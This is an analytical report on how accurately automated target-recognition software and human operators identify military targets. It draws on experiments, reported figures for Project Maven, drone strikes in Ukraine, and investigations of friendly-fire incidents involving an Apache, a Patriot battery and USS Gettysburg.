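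Confirmation also takes the most work, because the operator has to check every declaration, including the easy ones. If the software is nearly always right, the operator may start to confirm out of habit. In the example, an operator who accepted everything would finish in time but reject none of the 100 mistakes, the same result as using the software alone.

### When people receive only the uncertain cases

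A system can save the operator's time by handling the cases it classifies with high confidence and passing on the rest. Designers may overestimate the operator's accuracy if they base the estimate on a normal mix of images, because the operator will see only the difficult ones.

Suppose the software keeps 80% of the cases and is right about 95% of those. People are right about 90% of all cases, so a designer might expect the team to be right about

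0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%.

But the cases that reach the operator are mostly smoky ones, on which people are right only 60% of the time. The actual result is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

The team of people and software is less accurate than people alone, who would be right about 90% of cases. People who are right about 90% of all cases and 60% of the smoky ones must be right about 97.5% of the others, which is better than the software's 95%. The team is less accurate because it gives the software the cases that people judge best, leaving people only the smoky ones. The software might still be needed for speed rather than accuracy, because people may be too slow to judge every case.

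Whether handing smoky cases to a person improves accuracy depends on how accurate the software would have been on them. The handoff raises overall accuracy from 86% to 88% if the software would have been correct in about 50% of those cases, but lowers it from 90% to 88% if the software would have been correct in about 70%. A low confidence score is not enough to show whether a handoff would help, because it estimates the software's chance of being right and not the person's.

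### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method of training software to take the person's accuracy into account. The software hands over an image x if

h(x) − c > m(x)

where m(x) is the probability that the software is right about the image, h(x) is the probability that the person is right, and c is the cost of the delay and extra work, expressed as a loss of accuracy. The table compares this with a simple rule that hands over every image on which the software's confidence is below 0.80. It assumes that c is 0.05 and that the software is well calibrated.

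| Image | Software right | Person right | Simple rule | Learning to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, ordinary view | 0.90 | 0.97 | Software answers | Person answers |
| Clear, unusual angle | 0.70 | 0.95 | Person answers | Person answers |
| Thick smoke | 0.65 | 0.60 | Person answers | Software answers |

To train such a system, engineers need the correct class of each image and a person's answer for it. They can then train the classifier and the rule for handing over images together. Training penalises the classifier for its errors on the images it keeps, and the rule for the person's errors on the images it hands over. The classifier can therefore focus on images that people find hard, and do worse on those they find easy, without making the team less accurate.

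A decision to fire depends on how likely the identification is to be right, as well as on whether the person or the software is more accurate. In thick smoke, the software in the example is more accurate than the person, but its probability of being right is only 0.65. That is far below the 0.95 required when wrongly declaring a target hostile is judged 20 times as bad as missing a hostile one, so neither the software nor the person should declare the target hostile.

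The method also depends on h(x) being accurate for the operator on duty. If Kogler's soldiers had supplied the training answers, the average would have fitted few of them, since some fired on every friend and others on none. The answers must come from people who had the same few seconds and the same smoke as the operator. If they came from people at a desk with unlimited time, h(x) would be too high and the software would pass the operator too many images.

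### Ten seconds from 300 metres

An object 300 metres away that approaches at 30 metres per second arrives in 10 seconds. In that time, the software has to process the images and display a result, and the operator has to notice it, recognise the object and decide.

Kogler's soldiers took an average of 3.4 seconds to fire their first shot at an enemy when they had no aid, and 3.3 seconds when they had one, including 1.9 seconds to query the target. Querying did not slow them down overall, because they decided faster after hearing the result. The targets were exposed only briefly, which limited how much the average could rise, but a serious delay would have led to more missed enemies, and Kogler found no significant increase in those.

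The average answer time in the virtual reality experiment was also 3.3 seconds, although a programming error added a varying delay of about a second for figures that started far away. Individual answers took between 0.2 and 18.6 seconds. In an earlier version of the same task, without points or other incentives to hurry, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average.

The table uses 3.3 seconds for each human judgement and assumes half a second for processing and display.

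| Step | Time since first usable image | Distance left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First usable image | 0 s | 300 m |
| Software displays an answer | 0.5 s | 285 m |
| Operator decides | 3.8 s | 186 m |
| Operator takes a second look and decides again | 7.1 s | 87 m |
| Object arrives | 10 s | 0 m |

The operator has time for one decision and probably a second look. At the slower pace of 15.7 seconds, the object would arrive before the operator had decided. If smoke hides the object until it is 150 metres away, only 5 seconds remain, and an operator working at the faster pace decides when it is 36 metres away. If the last safe moment to fire is at 100 metres, the operator has less than 2 seconds, which is shorter than either average decision time.

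These averages are also optimistic for real use. The soldiers knew that a target was about to appear, knew which two camouflage patterns it could have, and did not have to consult anyone. An operator who was looking at another screen would need extra time to notice the box. Faster software would save at most the half second allowed for processing and display.

### Does a person in the loop prevent misidentification?

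If smoke or darkness causes software to make wrong declarations, the operator has to check them through the same smoke or darkness, so the operator is not the independent check that people often assume. An operator who catches 90% of 50 wrong declarations leaves 5. At the 29% that Kogler's soldiers achieved with the darkest goggles, about 35 would remain.

Still, 35 is fewer than 50, and the soldiers corrected some of the faulty aid's errors at every light level. A person can also use information that isn't in the image, such as a radio message that a friendly patrol is on the road. The soldiers in these experiments had no such information, so the results probably understate what a well-informed operator with enough time could contribute.

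The results do not support treating people alone as a safe fallback. With the darkest goggles and no aid, trained soldiers fired on 68% of the friendly targets, although they knew some targets were friendly and had orders not to fire on them. The faulty aid reduced this to 28%. An operator and an imperfect aid can therefore do much better together than either alone, provided that at least one of them has reliable information about the target. In Kogler's experiment, the transponder supplied that information. When both depend on the same poor image, adding a person provides much less protection.

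Investigations of real incidents show what operators do when a wrong identification has deadly consequences, which no experiment can safely reproduce.

### What students and simulations cannot show

Much of the research on reliance used students, who are easier to recruit than soldiers. These studies can show that a display or the automation's error rate changes behaviour in a particular task, but the students' own error rates are poor predictions of how often trained crews will err. *Leading the Convoy* found that military participants in a simulated convoy task experienced the same situation differently from civilians and made different decisions. Soldiers might be more careful because they have learned to avoid friendly fire, or faster to shoot because they have learned that hesitation can be dangerous, and a study of students cannot show which effect is larger.

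Even experiments that use soldiers differ from combat. Kogler's soldiers were not under fire, and shooting at the wrong silhouette would not have killed anyone. Gardony and colleagues tried to add pressure with points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first, but they acknowledge that a laboratory cannot fully reproduce a real decision to kill. In combat, fear, exhaustion and loyalty to comrades could raise or lower the error rate.

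The aids used in these experiments also fail unrealistically often, because experimenters need to collect enough data in a few hours. Participants therefore soon learn to expect mistakes. Kogler's faulty aid failed to recognise two friends in every run of 15 targets. An operator in the field might see hundreds of correct identifications before the first wrong one, and by then might have stopped checking.

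## Evidence from field demonstrations and combat use

Systems used in the field face smoke, darkness and deception that experiments can only imitate. But armed forces and manufacturers choose which field results to release, whereas an experimenter records every trial. Most public claims about accuracy in the field come from manufacturers, officials or journalists and seldom include failures.

### The Maven figures from 2024

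Project Maven, a US military programme, began in 2017 by using software to find objects in drone video. Its main product, Maven Smart System, now shows detections from drones and satellites on a digital map together with other intelligence. It is a form of aided recognition, because people still decide what to strike.

The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024 and come from an article by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. Maven reportedly identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she saw an unclassified demonstration of the system when she visited the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023. That software is now about three years old, so the figures are not a guide to what Maven can do today.

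These figures are also hard to interpret. The comparison with people is fair only if the people and the system were tested on the same images, and the 60% could be either recall or precision.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, says that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. The two figures may come from different places, but both could be true of the same software. For example, if it correctly labels 80 of 100 people, vehicles and buildings but also mistakes 120 bushes and shadows for them, it finds 80% of the real objects, and 60% of its detections are wrong.

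Detection rates also depend on whether they are counted by frame or by object. Manson told Hendrix that the software in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so it could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The marks flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts, and they soon stopped using the software. A detector that marks an object in 60% of frames will probably mark it at some point within a few seconds, so the same performance could count as 60% by frame and close to 100% by object.

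The analysts later tried the software again, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. This is a good reason to use the software as an aid, but one case doesn't show how many hidden people it missed.

### Newer figures for Maven

Manson's 2026 book contains newer figures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The new background more than halved the success rate, much as an extra half kilometre of distance did for YOLOatr.

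The same review says the software struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in early 2022 Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The poor results in snow therefore reflected a lack of training images as well as any effect of snow on the picture. But the figure of less than 30% appeared two years later, so either the retraining had helped only in some cases or the figure described older software.

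False alarms also remained common. The world this wiki, a personal website that refers to Manson's book, says that Maven still produced about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. This figure is second-hand, but a rate per area is more useful than a percentage. If all ten are false alarms, an area of 10 by 10 kilometres contains 1,000 of them. If Maven also finds 40 of 50 real vehicles in that area, only about 4% of its detections are correct, and people or other sources of intelligence have to remove the rest.

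People may have little time to check the targets. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also reports that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. If 5% of 5,000 targets were wrong, people would have to catch 250 mistakes a day.

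### What officials have published

Officials have given more figures for speed than for accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the part of Maven that analyses images, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of the year was how quickly the models ran, and that latency, the delay before they produce a result, had improved by 80% in one year. He also said that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Faster processing leaves more time for a human check only if the military uses the saved time for that purpose.

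The agency has also created formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a summary of how a model works and how well it performed in tests. MeriTalk reports that the agency has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. A card with separate error rates for snow, darkness and smoke would be much better evidence than any of the percentages above. Outsiders have struggled to get such details because Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, according to Kraus.

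Even complete results for Maven would be little help in judging recognition at short range, where targets appear much larger. Whitworth says the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 percent of a satellite image. A vehicle 20 metres from a camera can be too large to fit in the frame.

### Demonstrations on drones

The US military has also tried to run target recognition on the weapon itself instead of at headquarters. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". Engineers had retrained Maven algorithms on a large collection of images of Chinese ships. The software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. On small drone boats, however, spray on the lens could make the software lose a ship it was tracking. Bureaucratic disputes and problems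 fitting the software to drones from different manufacturers also hampered the work, so poor recognition does not fully explain the lack of success.

A struggling programme can therefore still produce a successful demonstration, and the Swedish ALMA test in January 2026 needs the same caution. ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) is a programme of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and the recognition software came from Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a small drone that flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to TechRadar, BAE's release about the three-day event does not mention the strike.

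During the flight, the drone itself selected the vehicle from a few objects in an area that people had already chosen. People had set the mission and its limits, drawn a map that the drone relied on, and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not intervene. Someone also had to decide, through a rule or the training examples, that an engineering vehicle was worth more than the other objects.

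One success is compatible with almost any error rate, since a system that chose the right object on only half of its flights would have a 50% chance of the same result. TechRadar does not say how many earlier attempts there were, or whether the set of objects included a civilian vehicle or a friendly one of similar shape. If it included neither, the flight could not test the most dangerous kind of misidentification. The snow makes the result more interesting, given Maven's difficulties, but a single flight cannot show that the software had overcome them.

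A few more successes would not change this much. The drone software company Auterion announced a US test on January 13, 2026, in which one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets, as Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. If the three attacks were independent, a system that succeeds only 37% of the time would destroy all three targets one time in 20. The attacks were probably not independent, since all three drones flew at the same test range on the same day.

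### Software that follows a target chosen by a person

In most AI-guided attacks in Ukraine, a pilot rather than software has identified the target. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio links, and a drone often loses contact with its pilot just before impact, when it flies low. The pilot therefore marks an object on the video screen while the link still works, and the software keeps that object in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it.

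Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes in Salon how a Ukrainian drone struck what was probably a Russian tank in November 2025. The operator had selected the target before the drone lost its link. One Ukrainian guidance module takes over for the last 500 metres, which would take 20 seconds at 25 metres per second.

When the operator of a drone selects the target, the software only has to find the same patch of the image again in the next frame, which it can do without classifying the object as a tank or a tractor. Tracking can still fail if smoke hides the target, because the software may follow a similar object beside it when it reappears. Since the operator made the identification, such an attack provides evidence about tracking but hardly any about automated target recognition.

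An older New York Times report in the NZ Herald describes a Ukrainian test in which a drone automatically chased a man called Babenko on his motorcycle until his colleagues switched off the tracking. If the drone had carried explosives, it could have killed someone on its own side even though the tracker worked correctly.

In other cases people identify the target before the attack drone takes off. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) follows a Ukrainian pilot sent to attack a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, which another pilot had twice tried to hit with ordinary drones. A surveillance drone had already spotted signs of the team. If software guides the attack drone through jamming in a case like this, its success is not evidence that the software could have told an occupied warehouse from an empty one.

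### Software that selects the target

Ukraine's defence intelligence agency says the Russian V2U drone uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, for autonomous flight and target selection, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe writes that Russia reportedly fielded the V2U in early 2025, and that those recovered late that year no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need.

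These parts are evidence of what the drone could do, but not of how often it selects the right target. The V2U also uses its camera and computer to navigate, by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. A drone that carries a camera and computer might therefore select its own target or fly to a programmed location. An investigator has to examine the software to establish which.

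UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes Ukrainian experts who say that such software compares the camera image with stored examples and steers toward the best match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. If the expected tank has left, the best match may be a farm vehicle, unless the software can report no match. One expert warns that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

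Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, made a similar claim. He said that fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in a single test two years earlier, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. A manufacturer has a commercial interest in such a story, and McAuliffe notes that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether they chose the targets themselves.

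Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described another Ukrainian system, which attacked fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Digital Trends, he said these tests killed no civilians. He was not required to say how many drones flew or what else they hit. Fuel tanks are also large and stationary, so hitting one would not show that the software could identify vehicles.

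### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that software had guided the drone without a pilot, according to a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

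The evidence for the different parts of this account varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Similar drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| The drones had no antennas for an operator | Ukrainian officials and investigators, who showed reporters the wreckage of two |
| The computer in the attack held terrain pictures and code for recognising certain objects | Ukrainian officials, who said it was unencrypted |
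| The drone chose its exact target itself | Inference from the computer, the code and the missing antennas |
| That target was the propane tanks | Inference, which Kramer calls "most likely" |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The photographs show what was inside two other drones. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that missing antennas alone would not prove that a drone selected its target, because it could have followed a programmed route. The strongest evidence is therefore the code, but outsiders have to rely on the officials' description of it.

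Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. People had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, so the claim that it was "guided entirely by AI" needs some qualification. If the officials are right, the AI selected only where to aim once the drone arrived.

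It is unclear whether a misidentification caused the deaths. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the station. The software may have recognised the propane tanks but flown badly, or it may never have recognised them. Even if it had identified them perfectly, the drone would have carried a bomb into a civilian petrol station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming at pumps and propane tanks in these tests, so the most serious decision was people's choice of what the drone should look for.

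Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone's software had been "trained in virtual reality". Detectors that worked in simulated haze often did worse in real fog, and training on simulated scenes could similarly make the drone's software less reliable in real ones. If the software on the recovered drones still runs, investigators could test it directly by showing it pictures of propane tanks, water tanks and parked lorries in different light and counting its errors.

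### Why a hit rate is not an identification rate

Manufacturers and armed forces often describe a guided weapon by its hit rate, which is a poor measure of recognition. In a hypothetical group of 100 drones, for example, 20 crash or lose their way and the other 80 attack something.

| Object attacked | Attacks | Hits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy vehicle | 64 | 48 |
| Wreck or decoy | 12 | 9 |
| Civilian or friendly vehicle | 4 | 3 |
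| Total | 80 | 60 |

The drones hit what they aimed at in 75% of attacks, or 60% of launches. They correctly identified an enemy vehicle in 80% of attacks and destroyed an enemy vehicle in 48% of launches. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise any of these figures. If better guidance made every attack hit, the advertised hit rate would rise from 75% to 100%, but the drones would hit four civilian or friendly vehicles instead of three.

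Public counts from the war in Ukraine often lack the number of launches. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Sweden tests Ukrainian drones in bid to learn Russian tactics*, cites a pro-Russian website that has counted 3,959 strikes there by the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. That would be a strike in 79% of launches if Russia launched 5,000 Lancets, but 33% if it launched 12,000. The count also does not separate targets that software selected from those an operator did.

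Checking the identification after an attack is also difficult because the explosion destroys the drone's camera and often its computer. People who have only the last blurred picture may record an already burnt-out wreck as a new kill, especially if both the crew and the manufacturer benefit from a high kill count.

Kramer reports an argument that weapons with recognition software are safer than artillery shells or unguided bombs, which cannot identify what they will hit. This could be true even if the software makes many mistakes. Testing it would require comparing the number of civilians harmed per strike by each weapon, against similar targets in similar places. A high hit rate would not settle the question, because a drone can be far more precise than a shell and still hit the wrong vehicle.

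Light and weather complicate any such comparison. If crews launch mostly on clear days and keep their drones on the ground when smoke covers the target, an accurate combat record can show a high success rate but include almost no attacks through smoke. To support a claim about smoke or darkness, crews would have to record the visibility and the distance at which the software selected the target, for both failed and successful attacks.

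## Accident investigations: how a wrong identification leads to firing

After a friendly-fire incident, investigators can often reconstruct details that armed forces seldom publish about a successful attack, such as what the sensor showed, what people told each other and how long they had to decide. A person decided to fire in all three cases below, which are an attack by Apache helicopters in 1991, a Patriot battery's shootdown of a British jet in 2003 and a US cruiser's shootdown of a US Navy jet in 2024.

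### Apache helicopters in the desert, February 1991

Shortly before 1 a.m. on February 17, 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Army Apache helicopter fired two missiles at what its gunner took for Iraqi vehicles. The missiles destroyed an American Bradley fighting vehicle and an M113 armoured personnel carrier, killing two soldiers and wounding six. *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, includes a transcript of recordings from all three Apaches on the mission.

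There was no moonlight, and winds of more than 30 knots were blowing sand. US ground troops had reported enemy vehicles all evening. Their thermal sights could detect warm objects more than 4 kilometres away, but only as shapeless blips, and some earlier sightings had turned out to be camels or barrels. One company fired a missile at three supposed vehicles and then lost sight of them. It never learned whether it had hit them or whether they existed. The Apaches had to find them again.

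The battalion commander, who was the gunner in the lead Apache, saw two vehicles side by side about 6 kilometres away and described them as armoured personnel carriers. When another crew member asked whether anyone could make them out, a second gunner replied that they were "hot spots". The gunners were looking at screens less than 4 inches wide.

This was enough for detection and perhaps recognition, but not for telling friend from foe. The decision therefore depended on position, because the ground commanders believed any vehicle north of the American line had to be Iraqi. The battalion commander measured the vehicles' position with a laser, and the computer stored it correctly. But the screen listed it alongside positions he had typed in earlier, without distinguishing the two kinds. He read out the wrong one, the location of an earlier enemy sighting more than 5 kilometres from the vehicles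 he was looking at.

The ground commander had supplied that location himself, so he confirmed that the vehicles were enemy and told the Apaches to fire. His confirmation added no new evidence, though it sounded independent. The battalion commander misread the list at least three times before the attack.

The other two crews had better information. One gunner measured the vehicles' position to within about a kilometre but concluded that his own navigation equipment was faulty. The third crew's measurement also put the vehicles behind the American line, but the battalion commander told GAO that he had not heard that message. Another clue was that the location the commander read out was almost due north of his helicopter, while he was aiming about 70 degrees to the right of north.

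The two vehicles were together because the M113's radio had failed and a sergeant had driven his Bradley over to tell its crew that Apaches were coming. But their arrangement also seemed to fit the wrong identification. The ground troops thought they had hit one vehicle, and the battalion commander suggested that a second had pulled up to collect its passengers.

Lack of time does not explain the mistake. The helicopters had arrived about 25 minutes before the cease-fire that followed the attack. By the clock on the battalion commander's display, more than three minutes passed between his last full description of the scene to the ground commander and his preparations to fire the first missile. While preparing to fire, he said it was hard to pull the trigger.

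GAO concludes that human error, chiefly the misread position, was the primary cause, and rules out equipment failure. It says fatigue may have contributed, since the battalion commander had slept less than three hours. The poor thermal image mattered because it was not clear enough to reveal the position error. But two days earlier, another gunner from the same battalion had fired at a Bradley in daylight and clear visibility. That missile missed, apparently because he had selected the wrong sight.

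The Apaches also carried a simple automated identification system, a receiver that matched radar signals to known types and announced threats in an electronic voice. Tests on February 2 had confirmed that it misidentified an American ground radar as an enemy system. On the night of the attack, it repeatedly warned of enemy radar. One crew member dismissed the warnings, but the battalion commander believed them and decided not to send a helicopter forward for a closer look because enemy fire might destroy it. GAO could not establish whether the signals were friendly and does not count the receiver as a cause, but if the warnings were false, they discouraged the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

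### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado, March 2003

The Apache gunner identified the vehicles himself, whereas a Patriot air defence system classifies radar tracks automatically. On March 22, 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them; such missiles home in on radar transmitters. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The Cove,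 an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes.

The computer applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, and a jet descending to land also matched them. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Broad criteria are especially dangerous where friendly aircraft are common and anti-radiation missiles are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that for every missile, 1,000 friendly aircraft fly a path that fits the criteria, and 1 in 100 of those aircraft has a transponder that does not reply. Ten friendly aircraft and one missile then pass both tests, so only 1 in 11 tracks that pass both is a missile, a probability of about 0.09. That is too low to justify firing even at the 0.67 threshold from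 the earlier self-defence example.

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training did not focus on identifying false alarms. Experiments show that people often rely too much on automated aids even without such training.

The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying with a broken transponder, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the fault.

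The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented a reply to that query too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a wider picture of the air traffic. A delay in firing would probably have helped as well, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

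The two countries emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command said the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures.

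### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile arrived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's system showed the jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding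 that the team in the ship's combat information centre mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Here people took the lack of an identification to mean that the object was hostile. If they believed that no friendly aircraft were left in the air, it followed that an unknown object approaching the ships was an enemy, but friendly aircraft were still flying.

The crew also didn't know that the ship's IFF was not working, according to *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article on the defence news site TWZ. If a working system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. A broken system gets no reply from either, so silence doesn't change the odds. The crew may therefore have treated silence as strong evidence of a missile when it wasn't evidence either way.

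Other sources of information were failing too. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

Several people could have stopped the shots, but they had little time. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

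Investigators held the Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible. They found that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him regain a clear one. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group. It mentions no equipment faults. Training was a real problem, since the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. But better training alone would not have fixed the IFF problem, which a Navy official told reporters was a software fault affecting more than just cruisers.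 The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

### The school in Minab

Better sensors would not prevent every wrong strike. News reports attribute the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to outdated intelligence rather than a poor image. This explanation is provisional, because press reports are weaker evidence than the official findings on the Apache and Patriot cases.

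If it is correct, the mistake came before anyone aimed a weapon. A sharp image would only have helped the attackers hit the building they had wrongly listed as military. But the satellite images that Vals AI used in its tests contained clues that the building was a school, and a planner who compared such images with the old record could have noticed that they conflicted.

An outdated record can mislead a human planner as easily as it can mislead recognition software, so an allegation that software selected the school would need separate evidence. The battalion commander in the Apache made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. He identified the vehicles from a location in an earlier report, and he could not have seen from the image that he was wrong.

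### From a wrong identification to a wrong shot

One wrong identification can lead to several shots. After the first missile hit, the Apache gunner reported the target destroyed and fired at the second vehicle. He then saw people walking away and told the other crews to fire on them. Each decision relied on the original mistake, so an analyst who treated the shots as separate tests of the identification would count the same error several times.

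Failing to fire on a real threat can be just as deadly. If the Gettysburg, with its IFF broken, had refused to fire on anything marked "unknown", it would have left the strike group exposed to real cruise missiles, which would have had the same label. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

Holding fire was sometimes the better choice. On February 1, 1991, Apache crews from the same battalion believed ground vehicles had fired on them, but did not shoot back because the vehicles seemed to be within the American line. An informal investigation found no enemy vehicles in the area. On the evening before the fatal attack, a ground commander held back artillery because a neighbouring division had lost track of two of its own vehicles. Decisions like these rarely lead to a full investigation, so the record contains far more about mistaken shots than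 about decisions not to shoot.

A shot can also go wrong after a correct identification, if the software tracks the target and then loses it behind smoke. Suppose a hostile tank is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a civilian lorry 20 metres ahead at the same speed. The software predicts that the tank will keep its speed, but behind the smoke it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Its distance behind the predicted position after t seconds is

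½ × 3 × t²

This distance is 6 metres after 2 seconds and about 20 metres after 3.7 seconds. From then on, the lorry is closer to the predicted position than the tank is. Software that picks the object nearest that position would switch to following the lorry, and might still label it "hostile tank".

The probability that the tracked object is hostile after the gap is

p_after = p × s + b × (1 − s)

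where p is the probability before the gap, s is the probability that the software is still following the same object, and b is the probability that a different object nearby is hostile. If p is 0.97, s is 0.8 and b is 0.05, the result is 0.79. The system had enough certainty to pass the 0.95 threshold before the smoke, and no longer does. To stay above the threshold, s would have to be about 98%.

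In the Apache attack, ground troops lost sight of some supposed enemy vehicles. The helicopters then found two others, and everyone involved applied the earlier identification to those two. This is similar to a tracker losing its target in smoke, although that did not happen in any of the three incidents.

### What different safeguards would have changed

Requiring a person's consent would have changed nothing in these cases, because people had already consented. The Apache gunner had repeated permission from a ground commander. A second person's consent is useful if that person has different information and enough time to use it. The other Apache crews had measured the right location, and the Patriot crew's headquarters probably had a better picture of the air traffic. The lawyer on the carrier could see friendly tracks, but waiting for a call from there would have been risky if the objects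 had been missiles.

The person who approves a strike must also understand what the sensor can do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC’s Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a B-1B bomber's strike in Afghanistan that killed five US soldiers and one Afghan. Investigators blamed poor communication and a ground controller's mistake about the bomber's targeting capability.

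Armed forces can also bar weapons from firing in certain areas. The Apache gunner had told another crew they could shoot at anything north of a grid line. If the fire control computer had compared the laser-measured position with that line, it could have blocked both missiles. The check would have failed if it had used the location the gunner read out. It would also have needed a safety margin, because the helicopter's navigation system could drift by several hundred metres during a two-hour flight.

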